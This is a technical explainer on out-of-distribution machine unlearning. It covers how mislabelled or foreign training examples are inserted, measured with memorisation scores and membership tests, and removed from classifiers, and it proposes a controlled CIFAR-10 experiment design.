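# Out-of-distribution unlearning: removing data that does not belong to a model's task

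## What out-of-distribution unlearning is and why it is tested

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. In out-of-distribution unlearning, those examples never belonged to the model's task, because they have wrong labels, come from another task, or show classes the model was not meant to learn. Such examples often affect a model differently than ordinary ones do, so a removal method that works on one kind may fail on the other, and researchers test the two separately.

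### Forget set, retain set and reference model

Developers might train a classifier to sort photographs into birds, cats and trucks, using a training set of 1,000 labelled photographs, and later find that 20 of the pictures labelled "bird" show skirts. *Learn to Forget* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the unlearning method Forsaken, includes an experiment with this mistake built in. The 20 photographs of skirts are the forget set, the examples whose influence the developers want to remove. The other 980 are the retain set. The original model is the classifier trained on all 1,000 photographs. A reference model is one that the developers train from scratch, by the same procedure, on the retain set alone.

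Training a reference model solves the problem completely, but for a large model it means repeating the whole training run. Unlearning methods instead alter the original model's weights, with the aim of approximating the reference model using a fraction of the compute.

"Close" needs a definition, and chance complicates it. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so the same data yield a slightly different model each time. The comparison is therefore between two spreads of possible models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition, which comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting how much a result depends on any one person's data. Write A for the training procedure, D for the training set, F for the forget set and U for the unlearning procedure. Then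 U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr( A(D without F) ∈ R ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R ) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two spreads are identical and the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other, so someone who receives a single model can hardly tell which procedure produced it. That is approximate unlearning. Other measures of distance will serve, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, point out, as long as the baseline is always retraining without the forget set.

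A model can unlearn an example and still classify it correctly. If the developers delete one clear photograph of a sparrow, the reference model will very probably still classify it as a bird, because it was trained on hundreds of other bird photographs, and the unlearned model should do the same.

Liu and colleagues define perfect unlearning differently, without a reference model. Their definition uses an ideal membership test, a classifier that predicts from a model's output whether an example was in its training set. Unlearning is perfect when the test identifies every forget-set example as training data before removal and none afterwards, while the model's outputs on all other training examples stay exactly the same. Retraining would usually fail this last condition, because a fresh run shifts many outputs slightly. Anyone comparing success rates across papers has to check which of the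 two definitions each rate uses.

### Three kinds of out-of-distribution example

Liu and colleagues take their definition of out-of-distribution data from a 2020 paper by Hsu and colleagues on detecting foreign images. Let χ be the distribution that the task is meant to cover. A sample drawn from χ is in-distribution, and any other sample is out-of-distribution. The definition doesn't specify whether a sample is the picture alone or the picture with its label, but it must be the pair, because Liu and colleagues count mislabelled pictures from the right task as out-of-distribution. Read this way, the definition covers three cases.

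- A familiar input has a wrong label, such as a cat labelled "truck". Picture and label both belong to the task and only the pairing is foreign, so a right label exists.
- A foreign input has one of the task's labels, as with the skirt labelled "bird". Nothing like it should be in the data, and none of the three labels is right.
- The input's true class lies outside the label set. A photograph of a deer looks much like the other animal pictures, but the classifier has no class for deer.

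The skirt and the deer differ in degree. All three cases occur in real data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports how common such problems are in a widely used dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from American tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, invoice and résumé. The team checked every label by hand. They found that 3.84% of the pages had a wrong label and belonged in another category, 5.17% fitted none of the 16 categories, and 1.49% fitted two or more. The pages that fitted no category include both cases like the skirt and cases like the deer. An experiment that only swaps labels therefore imitates less than half of the problem pages in that dataset.

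Unlearning starts with a model whose weights a foreign example has already changed. Detecting foreign inputs at test time is a different problem, in which a trained model should abstain when a new input fits none of its labels.

Theorists also use the terms in a second sense. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) calls a problem in-distribution when the entire training set comes from the task's distribution and an adversary then picks which examples to delete, and out-of-distribution when the deleted examples can be anything. Its out-of-distribution results concern the worst possible forget set, which is much worse than some skirts in a dataset of birds.

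### Memorisation

Memorisation is the part of a model's performance on an example that it has only because that example was in the training set. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, write it as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(x) = Pr( a model trained on D gives x its label ) − Pr( a model trained on D without x gives x its label )

Suppose that 99% of models trained with the sparrow classify it as a bird, and 97% of models trained without it do too. Its score is the difference, 0.02. Now suppose the set contains a single picture of a skirt labelled "bird", and 98% of models trained with it reproduce the label, compared with 10% of models trained without it. Its score is 0.88. Nothing in the rest of the data indicates that this picture should count as a bird, so a model can fit the label only by storing it.

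Models often do not reproduce labelling errors in pictures they were not trained on. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the held-out validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For 1,892 images, every classifier's prediction disagreed with the label. Of these images, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the validation images overall.

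Some memorised examples do belong to the model's task, however. Feldman and Zhang estimated memorisation scores by training 2,000 models on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. About 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more, and on visual inspection the high-scoring examples were a mixture of mislabelled pictures, outliers and unusual examples. Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6%. Many memorised examples therefore improved accuracy, so a high score alone does not justify deleting an example.

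*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the score more sharply, arguing that it measures whether a model can generalise to an example from the rest of the data. The sparrow's low score therefore does not prove that the model stored nothing about it. The criticism matters much less for a randomly mislabelled picture, because generalisation contributes almost nothing and the score is close to plain accuracy on the example.

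The more serious exception is foreign data with a shared pattern. Larson and Leach found 494 pages whose text includes the phrase "image not available", mostly placeholders for missing documents, and 375 of them carried the label "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that they trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including 11 that had other labels. The classifiers had learned to label these pages "advertisement", and they would still do so if one placeholder were removed from the training set. Each page on its own would therefore have a memorisation score near zero, even though it is foreign. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, use the term statistical regularity for how far the examples to be removed share a pattern that a model can learn from some and apply to others. A model has to memorise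 foreign data of low regularity, but it can generalise from foreign data of high regularity as it does from data that belongs to its task.

Deleting the sparrow should change almost nothing, so that test hardly distinguishes a working method from one that does nothing. Deleting a memorised skirt should change the model's answer on that skirt and leave its answers on birds, cats and trucks alone. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to language models in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*. They measure memorisation as the gap between the log-probabilities that the original and reference models assign to a text. A model that never trained on the foreign text should perform about as well overall as one that did, so any general loss after unlearning is collateral damage from the method. They expect the same for ordinary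 text if the forget set is small.

### Where the need comes from

Liu and colleagues focus on foreign data mainly because a user may accidentally upload something private that has nothing to do with the task. The model may memorise it, and an attacker may later extract it. Large training sets do contain private material. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues examined CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. They found credit card numbers, passport numbers and an estimated 136,000 or more images of résumés. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites a count of roughly 12,000 working passwords and software access keys in a single archive of Common Crawl, a copy of the web widely used for training. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page. Hong and colleagues caution that a model trained on such data will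 not necessarily leak it.

Private data can also be in-distribution. Larson and Leach found personal details on 15,956 of their 400,000 pages, most densely in the résumé category, where a date of birth is normal. Removing one of those résumés is an in-distribution problem, however urgent it is for the person concerned.

Labelling errors are a more direct reason for this kind of unlearning, and they are hard to find. Seven annotators needed about two years to check the tobacco documents. Automatic detection did poorly because many of the errors followed the same pattern. Of the 3,878 pages that the team moved out of the "letter" category, 3,253 were memos. A model trained on such labels learns to make the same mistake confidently. Developers will therefore often start unlearning when they have found only some of the bad examples. The fraction they have found by then is called the discovery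 rate.

Another reason to test out-of-distribution unlearning is that people who request deletion are not a random sample of users. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Machine Unlearning* that groups against whom a model is biased may be more likely to ask. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) note in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that requesters can also react to earlier changes in the model and act together, as when a guild of romance authors votes to withdraw all its members' novels. This is a good reason to stop testing only on random forget sets, but a weaker reason to test on foreign data in particular, since the novels may be data the model was meant to learn from.

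### Untraining and unlearning

Suppose the developers of the bird classifier find only 5 of the 20 skirts. If they retrain on the remaining 995 photographs, which still include 15 skirts labelled "bird", the new model may go on calling skirts birds. Whether that counts as success depends on what the developers wanted, and Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate terms for the two aims.

Untraining undoes the effect of the examples in the forget set F. Its target is a model trained on D without F, as in the (ε, δ) definition above. Unlearning, in the narrower sense, removes the knowledge or behaviour that those examples represent. F may be only a part of F-full, the set of all training examples that show the behaviour. The target of unlearning is a model indistinguishable from one trained on D without F-full. In this example, that is the model trained on the 980 proper photographs. The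 two aims are the same when F contains every example of the behaviour.

The definition of unlearning is offered as a sketch, with an acknowledged gap. Five skirts do not determine which behaviour to remove, which might be "skirts labelled bird", "clothing labelled bird" or "any foreign picture". For some general abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, there may be no natural F-full. The terminology is also unsettled. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, while most of the literature, including *Learn to Forget*, uses one term for everything.

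Triantafillou and colleagues classify privacy requests and the removal of specified mislabelled points as untraining. They classify removing a corruption as unlearning when only some examples of it are available. Applying their definitions to the three kinds of out-of-distribution example gives the following division.

| Kind of example | Untraining is enough | Unlearning is needed |
|---|---|---|
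| Familiar input, wrong label | Scattered slips, such as one cat labelled "truck" | A systematic confusion found only in part, such as memos filed as letters |
| Foreign input with one of the task's labels | A private picture that one user uploaded by mistake | A recurring page found only in part, such as the placeholders labelled "advertisement" |
| True class outside the label set | One person's photograph of a deer | All trace of deer, starting from a few examples |

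In the right-hand column, even full retraining on the retain set can fail because the undiscovered examples are still in it. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues found in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) that retraining restored accuracy on the affected inputs only when the developers had identified nearly all of the manipulated data. Schoepf and colleagues attribute the severity of the problem to patterns shared across examples, since a model can relearn such a pattern from the few examples that remain, whereas a leftover random mislabelling has little effect on other inputs.

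## Building a forget set by mislabelling, by insertion from another task and by splitting labels

Few datasets come with a complete list of their bad examples, so researchers usually make a forget set themselves. They add out-of-place examples to a training set and train the original model on the mixture, so they know exactly which examples to remove. In *Learn to Forget*, Liu and colleagues do this in three ways. Other teams insert random strings into text, swap the labels of two classes, or shift the target values of a regression by a fixed amount.

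### The three procedures

**Mislabelling.** CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. STL-10 is a similar collection with 13,000 labelled photographs. Liu and colleagues pick STL-10 photographs at random, replace each label with another, and add the photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set.

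**Insertion from another task** adds examples from a dataset made for a different purpose. For example, the skirts labelled "bird" come from Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, and are added to CIFAR-10 or the related dataset CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The text version adds customers' product reviews to IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative.

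**Splitting labels** takes both the task data and the foreign examples from a single dataset. In the Reuters collection of news stories, 35 of the 46 topics form the task and the other 11 supply the foreign examples. The 20 Newsgroups collection contains messages from 20 online discussion groups. Groups 0 to 14 form the task, and the other five are foreign.

Liu and colleagues give the Reuters split as 35 and 16 in one place, 36 and 11 in another, and 35 and 11 in most of the results, but only the last pair adds up to 46. They also write "TinyImage" for Tiny ImageNet, which anyone reproducing the work could confuse with 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection from which both CIFAR sets were drawn. A forget set taken from that collection by mistake could include pictures already in the retain set.

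In every setup the forget set has 200 examples by default, picked at random with a mix of labels. Liu and colleagues also hold out 1,000 other examples from the same foreign source from training. Their removal method uses the original model's average output on these held-out examples as a target for the model's output on the forget set. The held-out examples are useful with any method, because they show how a model responds to similar foreign inputs it has not memorised.

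The same 200 examples make up quite different shares of the training data:

| Task | Source of foreign examples | Training examples for the task | 200 as a share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, mislabelled | 50,000 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.4% |
| IMDB | Customer reviews | 25,000 | 0.8% |
| Reuters, 35 topics | The other 11 topics | At most 8,982 | At least 2.2% |
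| 20 Newsgroups, 15 groups | The other 5 groups | At most 9,052 | At least 2.2% |

The true shares are probably about twice as large, since Liu and colleagues train the original model on only half of each dataset and use the other half to build the membership test. Either way, a difference between the image and text results could come from the difference in shares as easily as from the kind of data.

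### Where the constructions come from

Liu and colleagues call these "three common ways" to simulate out-of-distribution data and credit them to a paper on outlier detection, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018). That paper uses only one of the three, adding data from another dataset, and for a different purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted classifiers to be less confident on foreign inputs, so they trained each one on its usual data plus a large set of unlabelled outliers. The training target for each outlier was the uniform distribution, which gives every class equal probability. The paper uses Tiny ImageNet mainly as a task to be protected from outliers. It keeps all 20 groups of 20 Newsgroups in the task and does not mislabel any data.

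The label splits come from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 newsgroups and tested whether it was less confident on messages from the other five. They did the same with two versions of Reuters, splitting 8 topics into 6 and 2, and 52 topics into 40 and 12. Their paper does not include the split into 35 and 11. They also paired IMDB with customer reviews, and Liu and colleagues link to Hendrycks's code for that paper as their source for the reviews.

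Neither paper involves mislabelling. The "misclassified" examples in the earlier paper's title are correctly labelled test examples that a trained model classified wrongly.

Unlearning experiments also use the foreign examples differently. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed them to a model only after training, and the later paper trained a model on them with a target that favours no class. In an unlearning experiment, the model trains on each foreign example with a definite class label. The experimenter has to choose that label, and the outlier papers give no guidance on how to do so because their methods didn't require class labels for foreign examples.

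### What changes besides the label

An STL-10 photograph with a wrong label differs from ordinary CIFAR-10 data in two respects. Its label is wrong, and it also comes from another source. STL-10 photographs are 96 pixels square in the original and have to be shrunk to fit, which can leave traces in sharpness and texture. If a model forgets such a picture easily, the cause could be either. Separating them takes four forget sets:

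| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 photograph** | Ordinary training data | Only the label is foreign |
| **STL-10 photograph** | Only the source differs | The set that Liu and colleagues use |

Whether the bottom left cell counts as out-of-distribution depends on what the task is meant to cover. A correctly labelled STL-10 photo of a horse belongs if the task is to recognise ten kinds of thing in photographs, but not if the task is CIFAR-10 as collected.

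STL-10 and CIFAR-10 also differ in one of their ten classes, since STL-10 has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs. A random draw of 200 STL-10 images would include about 20 monkeys, for which every CIFAR-10 label is wrong. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they left the monkeys out, or whether they chose the wrong labels at random or by a rule.

The two constructions also used different training runs. With the STL-10 pictures added, the original model reached 96.15% accuracy on its training data and 72.72% on test data. With Tiny ImageNet pictures added, the same type of network reached 99.99% and 76.92%. The 200 added pictures probably can't explain a gap of that size by themselves, so the first network may have been trained less completely. Liu and colleagues count 120 of the 200 STL-10 pictures as "correctly identified" before removal, against 181 of the 200 from Tiny ImageNet. That difference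 may therefore reflect the training runs rather than the constructions.

Tiny ImageNet has a different weakness, which is that its classes overlap with those of the model's task. Some of its 200 classes, such as miniskirts, have no natural label in CIFAR-10, but tabby cats, Labrador retrievers, bullfrogs, geese and sports cars all do. A tabby labelled "truck" is a familiar input with a wrong label, and a reference model will very likely classify it as a cat. A tabby that happens to be labelled "cat" is hardly foreign. The overlap with CIFAR-100 is more direct, since both collections have classes for lions, bees, oranges and mushrooms. Unless the experimenter filters the classes, a random draw from Tiny ImageNet mixes all three kinds of out-of-distribution example with some ordinary data.

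The customer reviews are the least foreign of all, because they have the same two labels as the film reviews and share much of their vocabulary of praise and complaint. Liu and colleagues do not mention changing the labels. If they kept the original labels, the input, the label and the pairing are all reasonable, and only the subject is new. The original model classified 185 of the 200 reviews correctly before removal, but a model trained on film reviews alone might get many of these right too. Without the reference model's score on the same reviews, the figure is weak evidence of memorisation.

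Customer reviews are not necessarily foreign to the task just because a detector can pick them out. A detector that uses the classifier's confidence finds any difference from the training data, including differences that have nothing to do with whether the label is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel scored reviews this way, a film review from IMDB scored higher than a customer review 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 94% for snippets by professional film critics, which have the same subject and labels as the IMDB reviews but differ in length and style. It was only 75% for the five held-out newsgroups, although those messages are on topics outside the task.

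### Which label a held-out document carries

Splitting a single dataset by label avoids differences in source between the task data and the forget set. Both parts of 20 Newsgroups were collected and processed in the same way, so they differ only in topic. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues do the same with images, using 90 Tiny ImageNet classes as the task and taking 200 images that don't belong to it from the remaining classes. This is a cleaner comparison than their main image experiments.

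A classifier for 15 newsgroups normally has no output for a sixteenth, and Liu and colleagues do not say what label a message from the sixteenth group has during training. The network descriptions in their appendix suggest different answers for the two datasets. The Reuters network has 35 outputs, one for each topic in the task, so a story on a held-out topic cannot keep its own label. A held-out newsgroup message could keep its label, because the newsgroup network has 20 outputs.

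The newsgroup description, with its 20 outputs, may refer to the in-distribution experiments that Liu and colleagues also ran on the full datasets. But the same experiments on Reuters would need 46 outputs, so at least one network in the study differs from its description. Three readings are possible, and each implies a different experiment.

1. *Each document gets a random label from the task.* Messages about guns are spread over space, hockey, medicine and so on. Nothing in the text predicts the label, so the model has to memorise each message. This is insertion from another task with the source held constant.
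2. *Each held-out topic gets one fixed label from the task.* All the messages about guns become "hockey". The model can learn this as a rule, which would survive the removal of a few messages, as with the placeholder pages labelled "advertisement".
3. *Each document keeps its own label, and the network has extra outputs.* No label is wrong. The 200 messages form five small classes of about 40 each, and removing them means removing five classes. The reference model has outputs for these classes but no examples of them, so it almost never predicts them. Forgetting will look dramatic, though the model has lost an ordinary ability and not a stored error.

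The published counts do not show which of the three readings is right. Liu and colleagues report that the original models correctly identified 146 of the 200 Reuters stories and 154 of the 200 newsgroup messages. Because there are only 35 outputs, "correctly" must mean agreement with an assigned label for the Reuters stories. For the newsgroup messages, it could mean agreement with either an assigned label or the true group. Under any of the three readings, the newsgroup count is hard to reconcile with the network's 99.93% accuracy on its training data. That accuracy allows about six errors in 9,000 messages, yet 46 of the inserted messages were not correctly identified. Either the accuracy figure leaves out the inserted messages, or the count measures something other than fit to the training label.

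Topics can also overlap. If the groups are numbered alphabetically, as they usually are, the five held-out groups cover Christianity, guns, the Middle East, miscellaneous politics and miscellaneous religion, while a group on atheism stays in the task. Many messages about religion could belong to either side of the split. The Reuters topics are very uneven in size, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that some topics in their 52-topic version have as few as three stories. An experiment with 200 forget examples and 1,000 spare ones needs 1,200 foreign stories, and 11 small topics may not contain that many, so it helps to count them before choosing the split.

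### Labels of the data, the model and the target

Much of this confusion comes from using the word "label" for several things. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) separates three of them. L_D is the level at which labels describe the forget set, L_M is the level of the classes that the model predicts, and L_T is the level of the concept that the developers want removed. A ≺ B means that A is narrower than B, as "boy" is narrower than "people".

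CIFAR-100 suits this analysis because its 100 classes are grouped into 20 official superclasses of five classes each. The superclass "people" consists of baby, boy, girl, man and woman. All four of the team's main CIFAR-100 experiments use the pictures of boys and girls as the forget set. They differ in whether the model predicts the 100 classes or the 20 superclasses, and in whether the developers want to remove boys and girls or all people.

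The comparison model is always retrained without any examples of the target concept. When the target is "people", its training data excludes babies, men and women as well as boys and girls, although the removal method is given only the examples of boys and girls. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, the aim in those two cases is unlearning, not untraining.

The last two columns of the table give the gap from the comparison model in percentage points, averaged over four measures: accuracy on the target concept, accuracy on the retained data, accuracy on test data, and the result of a membership test. Fine-tuning here means training a little more on everything outside the forget set. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the loss on the forget set.

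| Relation | Model predicts | To be removed | Gap, fine-tuning | Gap, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched: L_D = L_M = L_T | 100 classes | Boys and girls | 1.47 | 3.01 |
| Target mismatch: L_D = L_M ≺ L_T | 100 classes | People | 28.54 | 8.86 |
| Model mismatch: L_D = L_T ≺ L_M | 20 superclasses | Boys and girls | 4.58 | 39.68 |
| Data mismatch: L_D ≺ L_T = L_M | 20 superclasses | People | 37.15 | 2.43 |

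Gradient ascent and fine-tuning both do well when everything matches, the case most earlier work tested. In the model mismatch case, gradient ascent fails and fine-tuning does better. The retrained model still classifies 88% of the boys and girls as "people", because it has learned about people from babies, men and women. Gradient ascent pushes that figure down to 7%, which removes far too much. In the data mismatch case, gradient ascent does better. The superclass model represents all people similarly, so raising the loss on boys and girls also removes babies, men and women, as intended. Fine-tuning fails there because the remaining data still contain babies, men and women labelled "people", and the model keeps learning from them.

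Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by how close other examples are to the forget set in the model's representation. When the loss on the forget set rises, the loss on nearby examples tends to rise too, while distant examples are affected less. Their method, TARF, uses this by starting with gradient ascent on the forget set and recording which other classes lose accuracy as it does so. It treats those classes as part of the target and stops training on them. It then combines gradually weakening gradient ascent with normal training on the remaining classes, and finishes with normal training alone. In the four main cases, TARF did better than the existing methods or about as well as the best of them. In six further cases on CIFAR-100, its gap was between 0.43 and 2.31 points, compared with 5.59 to 37.23 for gradient ascent. TARF has an advantage in the target mismatch case, where the team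 assumes that developers know how many of the remaining classes belong to the target.

All of these forget sets consist of correctly labelled pictures from the task, so none of the four relations describes a skirt labelled "bird". The closest is model mismatch, because skirts and birds share one output, as boys and men share the output "people", and the aim is to remove one without the other. Skirts should be easier to remove, since a network probably represents skirts and birds less similarly than boys and men. This prediction follows from the distance argument, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it. Their scheme is still useful for foreign data because the experimenter must specify the forget set's labels, the classes the model can predict, and what unlearning should remove.

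### A design for CIFAR-10 with 200 inserted images

The following design inserts 200 foreign images into CIFAR-10 and changes one thing at a time.

Every condition can use the same retain set, the 49,800 CIFAR-10 training images left after setting aside 20 from each class, 200 in total. Each original model trains on the retain set plus one forget set of 200 images, so the training set always has 50,000. One group of reference models, trained on the retain set alone, serves for every comparison.

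CIFAR-100 is a better source of foreign images than Tiny ImageNet because its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's and come from the same parent collection. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 have no class in common, but some classes are close. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that CIFAR-100 has a "pickup truck" class while CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks, so it is safest to avoid animals and vehicles altogether. Ten suitable classes, each with 500 training images, are bottles, bowls, clocks, computer keyboards, telephones, lamps, chairs, wardrobes, roses and mushrooms. Twenty images from each class go into the forget set, and another 100 from each make up the 1,000 spare images. A removal method should not be judged on images it used as a target, so the unseen examples for the membership test can come from the remaining 380 per class, which no method uses.

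**Build four forget sets.**

| Set | Images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 200 CIFAR-10 images set aside | Right |
| B | The same 200 images as in A | Wrong, spread over the other nine classes |
| C | 200 CIFAR-100 images | Two images from each foreign class for each of the ten labels |
| D | The same 200 images as in C | One label for each foreign class, such as "bird" for every bottle |

Every label occurs 20 times in every set. In set B, two images from each class get each of the nine wrong labels, and the two remaining images get the next label in the list. Set A is the matched in-distribution control, and differs from B only in whether the label is right. In both B and C, the image does not predict the label, so the main difference between them is whether the image belongs to the task. C and D differ only in statistical regularity.

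The foreign images cannot be labelled correctly, because none of the ten labels fits a bottle. Adding an eleventh output for bottles would provide a correct label, but would turn the experiment into the removal of a small class. A direct comparison with the mislabelling experiment of Liu and colleagues would need two more sets made from the same 200 STL-10 photographs, one with correct labels and one with wrong labels, with the monkeys left out.

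**Check for overlap before training the original models.** This takes three steps.

- Search for near-copies of each forget-set image in the retain set, the test set and the spare images, by comparing pixels or a network's internal features. A near-copy with the right label in the retain set would work against the wrong label in set B. A near-copy among the spare images would mean that the "unseen" picture had in effect been seen.
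- Look through the 200 foreign images by eye for stray content, such as a cat on a chair. Hendrycks and colleagues took similar care with outliers for a house-number classifier, removing letters such as "O" and "l" because they can look like digits.
- Run the reference models on the foreign images. If they put nearly all the images of one class under a single label with high confidence, inspect that class again. Confidence alone does not prove overlap, since Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of unrelated scenes. For set D, avoid giving a foreign class the label that the reference models already prefer for it.

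The starting points differ greatly between the sets, so accuracy after removal should be compared with the reference models' expected accuracy on the same set, not across sets. If the reference models have 95% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, they will give about 190 of the 200 images in set A their training label. They will match the wrong label on only one or two images in set B, and on about 20 in set C, because each foreign class is spread evenly over the ten labels. A method that reduces accuracy to zero on set C or to 50% on set A has therefore overshot.

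All four sets should use the same learning rate and number of steps for removal. Otherwise, a difference between A and C may only show that someone tuned one more carefully. These settings should come from tuning on a separate draw of images, with other CIFAR-100 classes for the foreign ones. The whole experiment should be repeated with several random seeds. Liu and colleagues average over ten trials, which here would mean 40 original models and ten reference models. Their CIFAR-10 retraining took about 18 minutes on one Tesla V100 graphics processor, so at that speed the 50 training runs would take about 15 hours.

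The experiment can also test incomplete discovery by giving the removal method only ten of the 20 images from each foreign class in sets C and D. Untraining is then compared with a model trained on everything except the 100 discovered images, and unlearning with a model trained on only the 49,800 clean images. With set C, the two comparison models should treat new pictures of bottles similarly. With set D, the untraining comparison model will probably still classify bottles as birds, so experimenters should choose between untraining and unlearning before they start.

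## Measuring memorisation before removal and forgetting after it

The first step is to check that the original model memorised the foreign examples, because otherwise every removal method will seem to work on them. Counting how often the model reproduces the forget set's labels is a good check for randomly mislabelled pictures, but a poor one for the customer reviews, which have only two labels. Liu and colleagues rely mainly on a membership test, which uses the model's full output rather than just its top prediction.

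### How a membership test works

For each picture, a classifier outputs a confidence vector, a list of probabilities with one entry per class. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, and a membership test learns to recognise the difference. Training the test requires outputs from a shadow model, a model whose training data the tester knows. Liu and colleagues proceed in four steps.

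1. They split the dataset at random into two halves. One half trains the original model. The other trains the shadow model, which has the same architecture and settings.
2. They run the shadow model on examples it trained on and on examples it did not, and record the confidence vectors.
3. They train a second classifier to tell the two groups of vectors apart. They use XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees.
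4. They give this classifier the original model's output for each forget-set example. After removal, they give it the unlearned model's output for the same examples.

The test makes many mistakes. For CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet pictures inserted, it recognised 89.48% of the training examples, and 83.33% of the examples it labelled as training examples were correctly labelled. Its overall accuracy was 84.21%. These figures imply that it also labelled about 22% of unseen examples as training examples.

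### Counts before removal

In Liu and colleagues' six experiments, the test classified between 117 and 195 of the 200 foreign examples as members before removal. The table also gives the model's accuracy on test data and the share of the whole training set that the same test classified as members.

| Foreign examples and task | Judged members, of 200 | Share of training set recognised | Accuracy with foreign data | Accuracy without |
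|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled STL-10 in CIFAR-10 | 168 | 87.74% | 72.72% | 77.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet in CIFAR-10 | 176 | 89.48% | 76.92% | 77.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet in CIFAR-100 | 117 | 99.76% | 47.89% | 50.74% |
| Customer reviews in IMDB | 195 | 88.38% | 85.34% | 85.70% |
| 11 Reuters topics in the other 35 | 192 | 86.62% | 77.89% | 79.91% |
| 5 newsgroups in the other 15 | 162 | 87.59% | 61.57% | 64.93% |

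A count like 176 may overstate memorisation, because the test might judge some of the pictures to be members even if the model had never seen them. For Tiny ImageNet in CIFAR-10, the test judges about nine pictures to be members when it is run on the reference model, which never saw them. Training on the pictures therefore accounts for about 167 of the 176. With the customer reviews, the test judged 195 to be members before removal and about 11 after retraining, so the original model did respond differently to reviews it had trained on.

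The CIFAR-100 count is low for a different reason. The test probably missed pictures that the model had memorised. It recognised almost the whole training set but only 117 of the 200 foreign pictures. Yet the model gave 155 of the foreign pictures their training label, so the test missed at least 38 of those. Some of the 155 may have had labels that matched their content, because the two collections overlap, but with 100 classes to choose from, chance can explain very few of the others.

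Liu and colleagues' figures show lower accuracy with the foreign examples in all six cases, by 0.4 to 5.3 points, although they write that these examples "do not obviously affect the performance of the target model". The smallest gap could be chance, and the largest may partly reflect that network's less complete training. The other four range from 1.1 to 3.4 points. In a further experiment with 90 Tiny ImageNet classes as the task, retraining without the foreign pictures raised accuracy by 2.06 points. It is surprising that 200 examples matter this much, and Liu and colleagues do not investigate why.

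Collateral damage should be measured by comparing accuracy after removal with the accuracy of the reference model, which is trained without the foreign pictures. In the second row, a method that keeps accuracy at 76.92% seems harmless next to the original model, but it is still a point below the reference model.

### The forgetting rate

Liu and colleagues define the forgetting rate as

FR = (AF − BF) / BT

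BT is the number of forget-set examples that the test classifies as members before removal, and BF is the number it classifies as non-members. AF is the number it classifies as non-members after removal. Subtracting BF from AF avoids crediting a method for examples that already looked unseen.

For Tiny ImageNet pictures in CIFAR-10, BT is 176 and BF is 24. Full retraining scored 94.89%, so the test classified 167 more pictures as non-members than before. That makes AF 191, with 9 of the 200 pictures still classified as members. Forsaken scored 98.29%, so 173 more pictures were classified as non-members than before, and 3 were still classified as members.

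The retrained model never saw any of the 200 pictures, so all nine are test errors. A method that reproduced retraining would also leave about nine. Forsaken's higher score therefore doesn't show that it removed the pictures' influence more thoroughly than retraining did. Liu and colleagues treat a higher rate as better, which fits their own definition of perfect unlearning, but under the usual definition the target is the rate that retraining achieves.

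The rate's numerator is also a net count. If removal turns 20 members into non-members and 5 non-members into members, the numerator is 15. Because BT differs between experiments, equal rates can correspond to different numbers of remaining members. It is clearer to report how many examples the test still classifies as members, next to the same number for the reference model.

More recent work often directly measures how far the unlearned model is from a retrained one. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares the two models on four measures and averages the gaps. Three of the measures are accuracy on the retain set, the forget set and the test data. The fourth is how well a membership test separates forget-set examples from unseen ones, where 50% is chance. The best possible score is an average gap of zero, so a method gains nothing by forgetting more than retraining would.

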